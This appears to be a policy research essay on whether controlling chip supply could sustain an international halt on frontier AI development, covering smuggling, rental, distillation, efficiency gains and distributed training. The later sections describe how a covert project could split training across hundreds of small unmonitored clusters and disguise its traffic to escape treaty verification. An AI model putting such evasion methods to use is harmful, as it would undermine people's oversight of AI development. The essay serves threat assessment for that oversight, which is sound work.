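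Estimates of the share of smuggling that investigators notice are close to guesses. Epoch AI's median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The three models are also not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its 2024 count of dealers from CNAS.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. National trade statistics often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but this gap is very large. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on AI servers at typical 2025 prices, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

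*No Red Flags*, a more recent SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives a higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly 1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many are older chips that use more power for the same work. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis' commercial database, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

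Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3.3% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (median), with a range of 1.4% to 8%. The SemiAnalysis figure is 2% to 3.5% of today's stock of around 50 million.

Smugglers also seem to take a fairly steady share of new chips. If the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in January, it gained about 4 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 14 million in 2025. Smuggling and the supply of new chips both tripled, and smugglers took between 3 and 4% of each year's increase.

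### The largest cases

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 Nvidia chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. One developer with all of them could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about 100 days. But the indictment says the servers passed through a network of brokers, so they probably went to many buyers. It identifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China.

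The other large case is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 or so went to China. The journalist Jing Yang, interviewed in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), describes a $7.5 billion chip gap that points to other intermediaries as well.

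Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department acted on 23 November 2026. By then Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He has since returned.

Most other prosecutions are far smaller. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, equivalent to about 15,600 H100s. In the United States, Hao Global's plea deal covers 1,776 H100-equivalents, a case against ALX Solutions involves about 1,600, and another involves 400 older A100s. CNAS notes that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that the smuggling has rarely led to penalties.

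Large diversions at least leave records. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with the servers on site revealed the gap, and inspectors would make the same check under a halt. Getting the government to act on the gap took longer than finding it.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's chips can train its models on chips owned by someone else in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules do not cover supplying computing power over a network, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

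ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports an estimate that China has remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100 chips in 2026, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

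A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

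"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Together they could perform roughly 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But a developer would need more than 260 such sites to reach the 200,000 H100s that Nesov assumes for a frontier run, and the rule treats data centres that share work over a network as a single site.

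The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier that month, it had been looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

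Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If computing power alone sets Moonshot's pace, a doubling of the gap suggests that about half of its capacity is abroad. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Companies that are running late have a reason to blame Washington, so these forecasts deserve some caution and are weaker evidence than the cancelled contract.

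Chinese companies' loss of access did not take the chips out of use. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in less than a month.

### Copying the answers of leading models

Chip counts understate what Chinese developers can do, because these developers can also learn from a competitor's model. In a technique called distillation, developers send a stronger model huge numbers of questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. This lets them skip some of the trial and error that makes up much of modern training, so they need fewer chips.

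Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026 despite the company's limited computing resources (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If even part of this is true, K3 is weak evidence that a developer can reach the frontier with few chips and no access to better models.

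Distillation also becomes harder when the stronger model's owner resists it. One of The Business Times's sources attributed Z.AI's delay partly to improved safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a halt, the leading models would stop improving. Copying them could still bring more developers up to the frontier, but would be much less useful for going beyond it.

### What the leaks imply for a halt

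The case against a halt is that a government unable to keep chips from one country could not keep them from every dangerous project in the world. Enforcement under a halt would also have to be much stricter. To keep one secret project below a training limit of 10^27 FLOP a year, governments could let it obtain only about 0.15% of today's chip stock, or roughly half that if the project used 8-bit arithmetic. Smugglers have moved about 3% of the stock into China, and Washington took four years to restrict the renting of chips, which companies were doing openly.

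Export controls deny chips to one buyer but leave the factories running. Buyers in neighbouring countries can still order as many chips as they can afford, and smugglers divert a few percent of that very large trade. A production stop would leave no new chips to divert. *The Closing Window* also judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. The smuggling record is therefore poor evidence against a production stop, provided that governments control the factories.

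The smuggling record is much better evidence about the chips that already exist. Smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and that premium would probably rise if production stopped. If 1% of today's stock went missing in a year, the loss would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025. *The Closing Window* adds that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through accounts or sales documents. A halt that allowed existing chips to keep running would need far better enforcement than the export controls have had.

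Advocates are right that the controls have caused shortages. Yang says in Leong's interview that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. If Washington ended smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales, the ratio would be 12. That implies that these three sources supply about half of the computing power Chinese firms are projected to have in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would depend mostly on Chinese factories, and could be from 5 to 17.

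But the controls were meant to preserve a lead, whereas a halt has to keep everyone below a fixed limit. Smuggling, legal purchases and domestic production together gave China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, nine times what Nesov assumes for the largest training run of 2026. Chinese developers can therefore have enough chips for one dangerous project even if they don't have enough for everything they want to do.

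Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the United States has had to enforce its export controls without China's help. If Beijing joined a halt, Chinese police and inspectors could go after the dealers and data centres, and leakage would probably be much lower. A halt that the United States and its allies imposed on China would have the same enforcement problem as the export controls.

Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because they stay in a known building with a known owner. Rhodium Group considers a policy that would channel Chinese demand through the big American cloud companies. The policy would narrow the American lead to between three and five times by 2030, but Washington could order those companies to cut off access to the chips if it decided on a halt.

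Washington has less direct power over foreign data-centre owners. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. After a production stop, Washington would have no next generation to withhold and would depend much more on the governments of Malaysia, Thailand and other host countries to make their data centres comply.

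## Judging how fast efficiency gains reduce the chips needed

The ASML and TSMC monopolies could last another ten years and still matter less each year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer chips. A secret project with 20,000 H100s has a tenth of what Nesov assumes for the largest training run of 2026. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold in a year, the same chips could match that run in 2027, even if the project got no more from smuggling or new factories.

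Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though part of the gain comes from better training data. They usually express it as a yearly factor, g. A capability that costs C FLOP to train today will, after t years, cost

C / g^t

Scher and Thiergart point out that if training efficiency triples each year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips improve too, but the computing power a dollar buys grows by only about 30% a year. Stopping chip production would end most of that improvement, but people could still improve training methods.

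*The Closing Window* quotes estimates of g from 3 to 60. After three years, the number of chips needed would fall 27-fold at the low end and 216,000-fold at the high end. How long a chip-based halt can last therefore depends heavily on the true value of g.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

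error = A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The formula represents better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more data than they really were. At the growth rate that fit best, the compute needed halved about every eight months.

This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and to reason. The formula also falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the objection is potentially devastating.

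The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and measures something different: how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after another developer has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average is a 57-fold reduction per year, which Scher rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

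The individual results range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest figure comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, after an unusually large training run, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a similar error. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

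Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But Scher chose these models because both were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison can't establish the average rate.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments instead of relying on records of past models. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, unrelated to SemiAnalysis.) They took a published model design and public training data from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. The compute needed by the best methods fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain.

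| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |
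| Scher, measured | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up, including the following year | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not directly comparable because some are 95% confidence intervals, others are 80% intervals based on judgement, and the narrow one for Patel and Han covers only one standard deviation. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later update with more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

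Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can use distillation and already knows that the goal is achievable. The usual compute figure for a distilled model also leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include training the larger model.

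Simple long-run comparisons favour the lower and middle estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A gain of 10 times a year would compound to a million-fold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems a lot for two models with fairly similar designs. At 60 times a year, a job that takes 200,000 H100s in 2026 would need one in 2029. That rate may describe catching up over a year or two, but it is a poor basis for planning a decade ahead.

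### Why the fall in AI prices is a different measure

A more recent and widely quoted figure measures falling prices, though it sounds like another estimate of algorithmic progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary Epoch AI published in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

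This is the price of running a model, which doesn't directly measure how many chips someone needs to train one. Cheaper hardware and competition both lower it. The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before rivals match it. Some AI companies also sell at a loss, which lowers prices without better technology.

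Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which many companies can offer. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year. Using 13 in the formula for training compute would therefore probably overstate how quickly better methods weaken a halt.

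### How long a training cap holds

A cap on training compute is useful only while dangerous capabilities cost more than the cap allows. If a capability costs C today and the cap is K, the number of years until it fits under the cap is

t = log(C / K) / log(g)

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the compute it needs must fall 100-fold to reach the cap. The last column shows the same calculation for Nesov's estimate of the largest run of 2026, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

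| Yearly factor | Compute needed halves every | 10^26 fits under 10^24 after | 1.3 × 10^27 fits under 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 18 months | 10 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

Each tenfold cut in the cap gains only about two years if efficiency grows threefold a year, one year if it grows tenfold, and seven months if it grows sixtyfold. Each cut also makes enforcement much harder, because inspectors have to find clusters a tenth of the size.

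The 10^24 FLOP limit is already less strict than it was when MIRI proposed it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that two models near the frontier at the time, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24), were only slightly above the limit. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a developer using the methods of December 2026 could match either model with around 10^24 FLOP or less. Governments that adopted the cap now would therefore still allow the training of models roughly as capable as these.

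The calculation works best for capabilities that someone already has, but halts are mainly meant to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached, whose compute requirements are unknown. If a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a secret project would have no stronger model to copy, so the high catch-up rates would not apply. That model would take 8.4 years to fit under the cap if efficiency tripled each year, or four years if it rose tenfold each year. If the model would instead take 10^26 FLOP today, it would fit under the cap much sooner, and nobody can currently tell which figure is right.

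### Whether large-scale gains help small runs

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after the researchers added other studies' estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

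Much of the gap comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to typical large training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. Developers therefore gained much of their efficiency by using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, although in the statistics these gains looked like the result of a steady stream of new ideas.

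A cap could interrupt that process. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the consequences using an earlier version of the Gundlach study. As training runs grew from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months. For a developer limited to runs of 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, or grown about 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of that slower progress came from the invention of the transformer, a gain that can't be repeated. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would be more effective than earlier work assumed.

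That conclusion is probably right in direction, but it may not help much at the caps governments are likely to consider. An H100 can perform 10^18 FLOP in under an hour. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows runs a million times larger, and the methods developers know today already work very well at that size. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs more than ten thousand times larger.

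Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B shows that recent efficiency gains also apply to training runs below the cap. It reasons at length before answering, a technique that companies developed on much larger models, and training it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Forethought suspects that training a model to reason fails below some size, because the model has to solve a problem occasionally before its developers can reward the solution. If so, a model above that size can still be trained within MIRI's cap. However, Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of larger models, so a developer without access to a stronger model might have needed more compute.

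### Whether a halt would slow the search for better methods

Developers need chips to find better methods as well as to use them. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Some ideas seem pointless until models are big enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason in 2019 would probably have been a waste of time. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those caused by regulation or the chip supply chain, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

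Other evidence suggests that the slowdown would be modest. In 2025 Peter Barnett, the MIRI researcher who wrote *The Closing Window*, catalogued 36 methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. A rule limiting researchers to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the methods. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest a modest slowdown, though they were not designed to test for one. The researchers could see the transformer pulling ahead of the LSTM in runs that take one modern chip less than an hour. They already knew which design would win, but a researcher who compared many new designs at several small sizes might spot the next transformer this way.

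Data work may be the hardest part to slow down. A researcher can train small models on differently filtered data and compare the results with little compute. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could do a lot of this testing. But they warn that filtering probably helps large models less than the small ones they trained, and that most of the public data sets they compared are selections from the same stock of web pages. Developers can select from that stock only a limited number of times.

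A halt would also give companies less reason to pay for efficiency research, since they could not use a new method to train a bigger model. They would still want to run their existing models more cheaply, though, and some of that work reduces training costs too. Companies might stop publishing their research, or governments might make them stop, which would slow secret projects that depend on other people's papers.

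This evidence suggests that a well-enforced halt would slow algorithmic progress but not end it. A reasonable guess is that progress on capabilities beyond the present frontier would continue at a factor of 2 to 5 a year, as long as people do most of the research. Progress would probably be faster for the first year or two on capabilities that existing models already have, because developers could still train on those models' answers.

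### Limits on research once AI does much of it

A government that cannot accept even a factor of 2 has to restrict research. *The Closing Window* expects some restrictions to be necessary in any halt lasting more than a few months. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train across many small sites. Governments would keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Researchers could evade these controls by moving to a country that refused to take part, and a government could hide a classified programme much as it could hide a military data centre.

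The usefulness of limits on research depends on how large training runs become. Forethought argues that if a cap keeps runs small, a ban on research is less necessary, because many good ideas would have little effect at that size. If runs keep growing, a ban is less likely to work. The AI Futures Project's plan for reaching superintelligence in 2040 would let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing the discovery of better methods. At that scale, good ideas would be hard to miss. For example, if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, someone would notice it now, because even a badly built one might outperform an LSTM a hundredfold.

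Interviews with researchers become much less informative once AI systems do the research, because a company could then test thousands of ideas with very few employees. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. The largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit. Anyone who had downloaded one that was good at AI research could run it there.

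AI already helps with the software side of this work. Epoch AI's research index, *AI software progress*, reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed a very demanding piece of code on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Writing code is only part of research, but experiments require a lot of code.

Progress could then speed up on its own. In a common model, whether it does depends on how much efficiency improves when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress accelerates, because better AI improves research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Below that threshold, progress slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of it. Epoch AI's article argues that these estimates are too optimistic about what research alone can do, because they overlook how much past progress depended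 on larger training runs. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds that even millions of virtual researchers might be unable to divide up the work and recombine the results well enough to progress much faster.

Ho nevertheless puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at about 15% if AI research becomes fully automated. Such a gain would reduce the compute needed to match the largest training run of 2026 to about 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin to require approval. No realistic chip controls would prevent a run of that size.

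Governments could respond by monitoring how people use existing models. Data-centre operators could block requests for AI research, or run only approved models that are too weak to do it. According to *The Closing Window*, this is substantially harder than restricting training, because it requires watching every small cluster that can run a capable model. Limits on AI research are therefore most likely to work if governments adopt them before models that can do the research are widely available for download. After that, a ban would in practice restrict only the companies and people willing to obey it.

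### Training one model across many sites

Efficiency gains reduce the total number of chips a project needs. Distributed training leaves that total about the same, or raises it slightly, but lets the project spread the chips across many small sites that inspectors are less likely to notice. This is difficult because chips normally exchange results after every training step, each of which lasts a few seconds or less, and the internet is far too slow for that.

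Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known solution, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each site independently trains a copy of the same model on its own share of the data for hundreds of steps, then sends only the total change in each parameter. The system averages these changes across sites, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends the new version to every site. Each update also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which helps the model improve steadily.

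In the original experiments, eight groups of chips communicated once every 500 steps instead of at every step, and the model learned about as well as with ordinary training. Those models had at most 400 million parameters. Later versions send each group's parameter changes in pieces while training continues, and round each number to as few as four bits. At four bits, the changes for a 72-billion-parameter model total 36 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can transmit in about five minutes.

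The American company Prime Intellect used the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The sites exchanged differences every 100 steps. Slow links wasted 17% of the chips' time when the sites were spread around the world and 4% when all of them were in the United States. A project also loses efficiency because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Google later found in experiments that this loss grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get larger.

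By early 2026 a group of volunteers and companies had used a related method to train Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained over the ordinary internet. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's limit but about 2,700 times less than Nesov's estimate for the largest run of 2026. Google's training of Gemini 2.5 across several data centres was far larger, but it relied on the company's own very fast network between a few huge sites that inspectors could easily find.

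A secret project could combine clusters that are each too small for MIRI's treaty to monitor. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they lost no efficiency. The project would need about 500 such clusters, or 8,000 H100s, to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. It would have to buy the chips without arousing suspicion, keep hundreds of sites running, and trust everyone who worked at them. This seems possible for a government but very difficult for anyone else.

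Memory limits such a project too. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, along with the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter, so 16 H100s can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters. *The Closing Window* therefore suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. It also considers asking internet providers to look for regular bursts of data between the sites, though a competent project could probably disguise them. Developers are working on ways to split one model between sites, which would weaken the memory limit but require much more communication.

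As long as frontier models need hundreds of thousands of chips, distributed training threatens a halt less than efficiency gains do. But the two reinforce each other. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a few thousand chips, a government could spread those chips across a few hundred ordinary-looking buildings.

### Longer reasoning at run time

Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This moves part of the computation from training to use. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the step from ordinary models to early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times more training compute.

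Reasoning takes little compute compared with training. A model that uses 1.2 trillion parameters at a time needs less than two hours of one H100's compute to produce a million tokens of reasoning. A project seeking a better answer to one important question could therefore use far more reasoning without coming near a training cap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* finds that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, this is often more efficient than giving it more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. But reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that it could not do before with any amount of reasoning. Under a halt, users could get more out of existing models by having them reason for longer, but some abilities would remain unavailable until someone trained a better model.

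Stopping chip production would limit how much models can reason, which a training cap does not, because each extra hour of reasoning uses chips that could be doing something else. If a dangerous project had to run millions of copies of a model that reasoned for days, a fixed stock of chips would be a serious obstacle, and only large data centres could host the project. Scarcity would not protect against harmful tasks that need little computing. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and few attackers would be deterred if a chip shortage raised that to $240.

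## Working out how long control of chip supply could still enable a halt

A halt that starts with orders to chip factories works only until someone can train a dangerous model on chips the authorities do not control. Better training methods and smuggling both shorten that time, and a simple formula expresses their effects on the same timescale.

### A formula for the time left

Let F be the number of FLOP that a dangerous training run would take with today's methods, S the number that a hidden cluster can perform in one run, and g, as before, the yearly factor for efficiency gains. The calculation is the same as for how long a training cap holds, with S in place of the cap:

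time left = ln(F / S) / ln(g)

Suppose that F is 10^27 and that someone has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, these perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1/29 of F. If efficiency triples every year, it improves 27-fold in three years, so the time left is just over three years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the time left is about ten months. A million hidden H100-equivalents could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is already more than F, so the formula gives a negative number.

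Nobody knows F, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges. The largest training run of 2026 probably took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If it did not produce a dangerous model, F is probably higher, although a smaller run with unusual methods might be dangerous. A middle value of 10^28 seems reasonable, but 2 × 10^27 or 10^30 would fit the evidence about as well. The table shows the years left if the hidden cluster has 10,000 H100-equivalents and runs for 100 days.

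| F (FLOP) | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10^27 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10^28 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10^29 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

F matters most if g is between 2 and 5, the most plausible range for capabilities beyond today's frontier. At g = 3, going from the top row to the bottom adds more than six years. The value of g matters more when F is high, because the gains then compound for longer.

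The leading companies' training compute grows about fivefold a year, and a threefold efficiency gain raises that to 15-fold. Without a halt, they would go from 1.3 × 10^27 to the equivalent of 10^28 in about nine months, compared with five years for the hidden cluster. But AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a longer delay, from 2030 to 2040. To hold back the hidden cluster for ten years at F = 10^28, governments would have to keep g at or below about 1.8.

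Governments cannot change F, but they can reduce S and perhaps g. Finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips adds 2.1 years at g = 3. Lowering g from 3 to 2 adds three years if F is 10^28. Limits on researchers' chips would probably not lower g that much on their own, so *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) recommends combining them with legal restrictions.

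Small differences between published estimates of the share of chips governments could find lead to very different training times. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, gives the group's estimate as 98.5%. With a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, that leaves 750,000 missing. One project that held them all could train a 10^28 FLOP model in 1.2 years at g = 3. Krueger's estimate of 99.9% leaves 50,000 missing, and training would take 3.7 years. Both times are pessimistic because the missing chips would probably belong to many owners. However, a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a single secret project. The plan's agreement begins in 2029, when the world would have several times as many chips as now.

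Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the same plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored ones. This is less reassuring for a halt. A secret project falls further behind under Plan A because the monitored projects keep growing, but during a halt the monitored projects stand still and the secret one only has to reach F.

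At g = 3, an owner willing to train for 11 months instead of 100 days could start with less efficient methods, but would finish only about five months sooner. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would bring the finish date forward by seven or eight months.

The formula also assumes that AI becomes dangerous at a sharp threshold, which may be wrong. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that, in the long run, even very large differences in compute spending produce only modest differences in capability. If so, small developers would gradually approach the leaders, and some dangerous abilities would become widespread without anyone crossing an obvious threshold. The paper describes the period before this as a "governance window", when rules can target a few large developers but small groups can also accumulate power.

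### What each year of delay costs

Smugglers have taken a fairly steady share of new chips, so until a halt begins, the hidden stock grows along with the world's total, which has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the gap between F and S shrinks 7.5-fold a year. Once production stops, only efficiency gains narrow the gap, so each year of waiting shortens the possible halt by about 1.8 years. With 10,000 hidden chips today and F = 10^28, the halt could last 5.2 years if it began now but 3.3 years if it began in December 2027.

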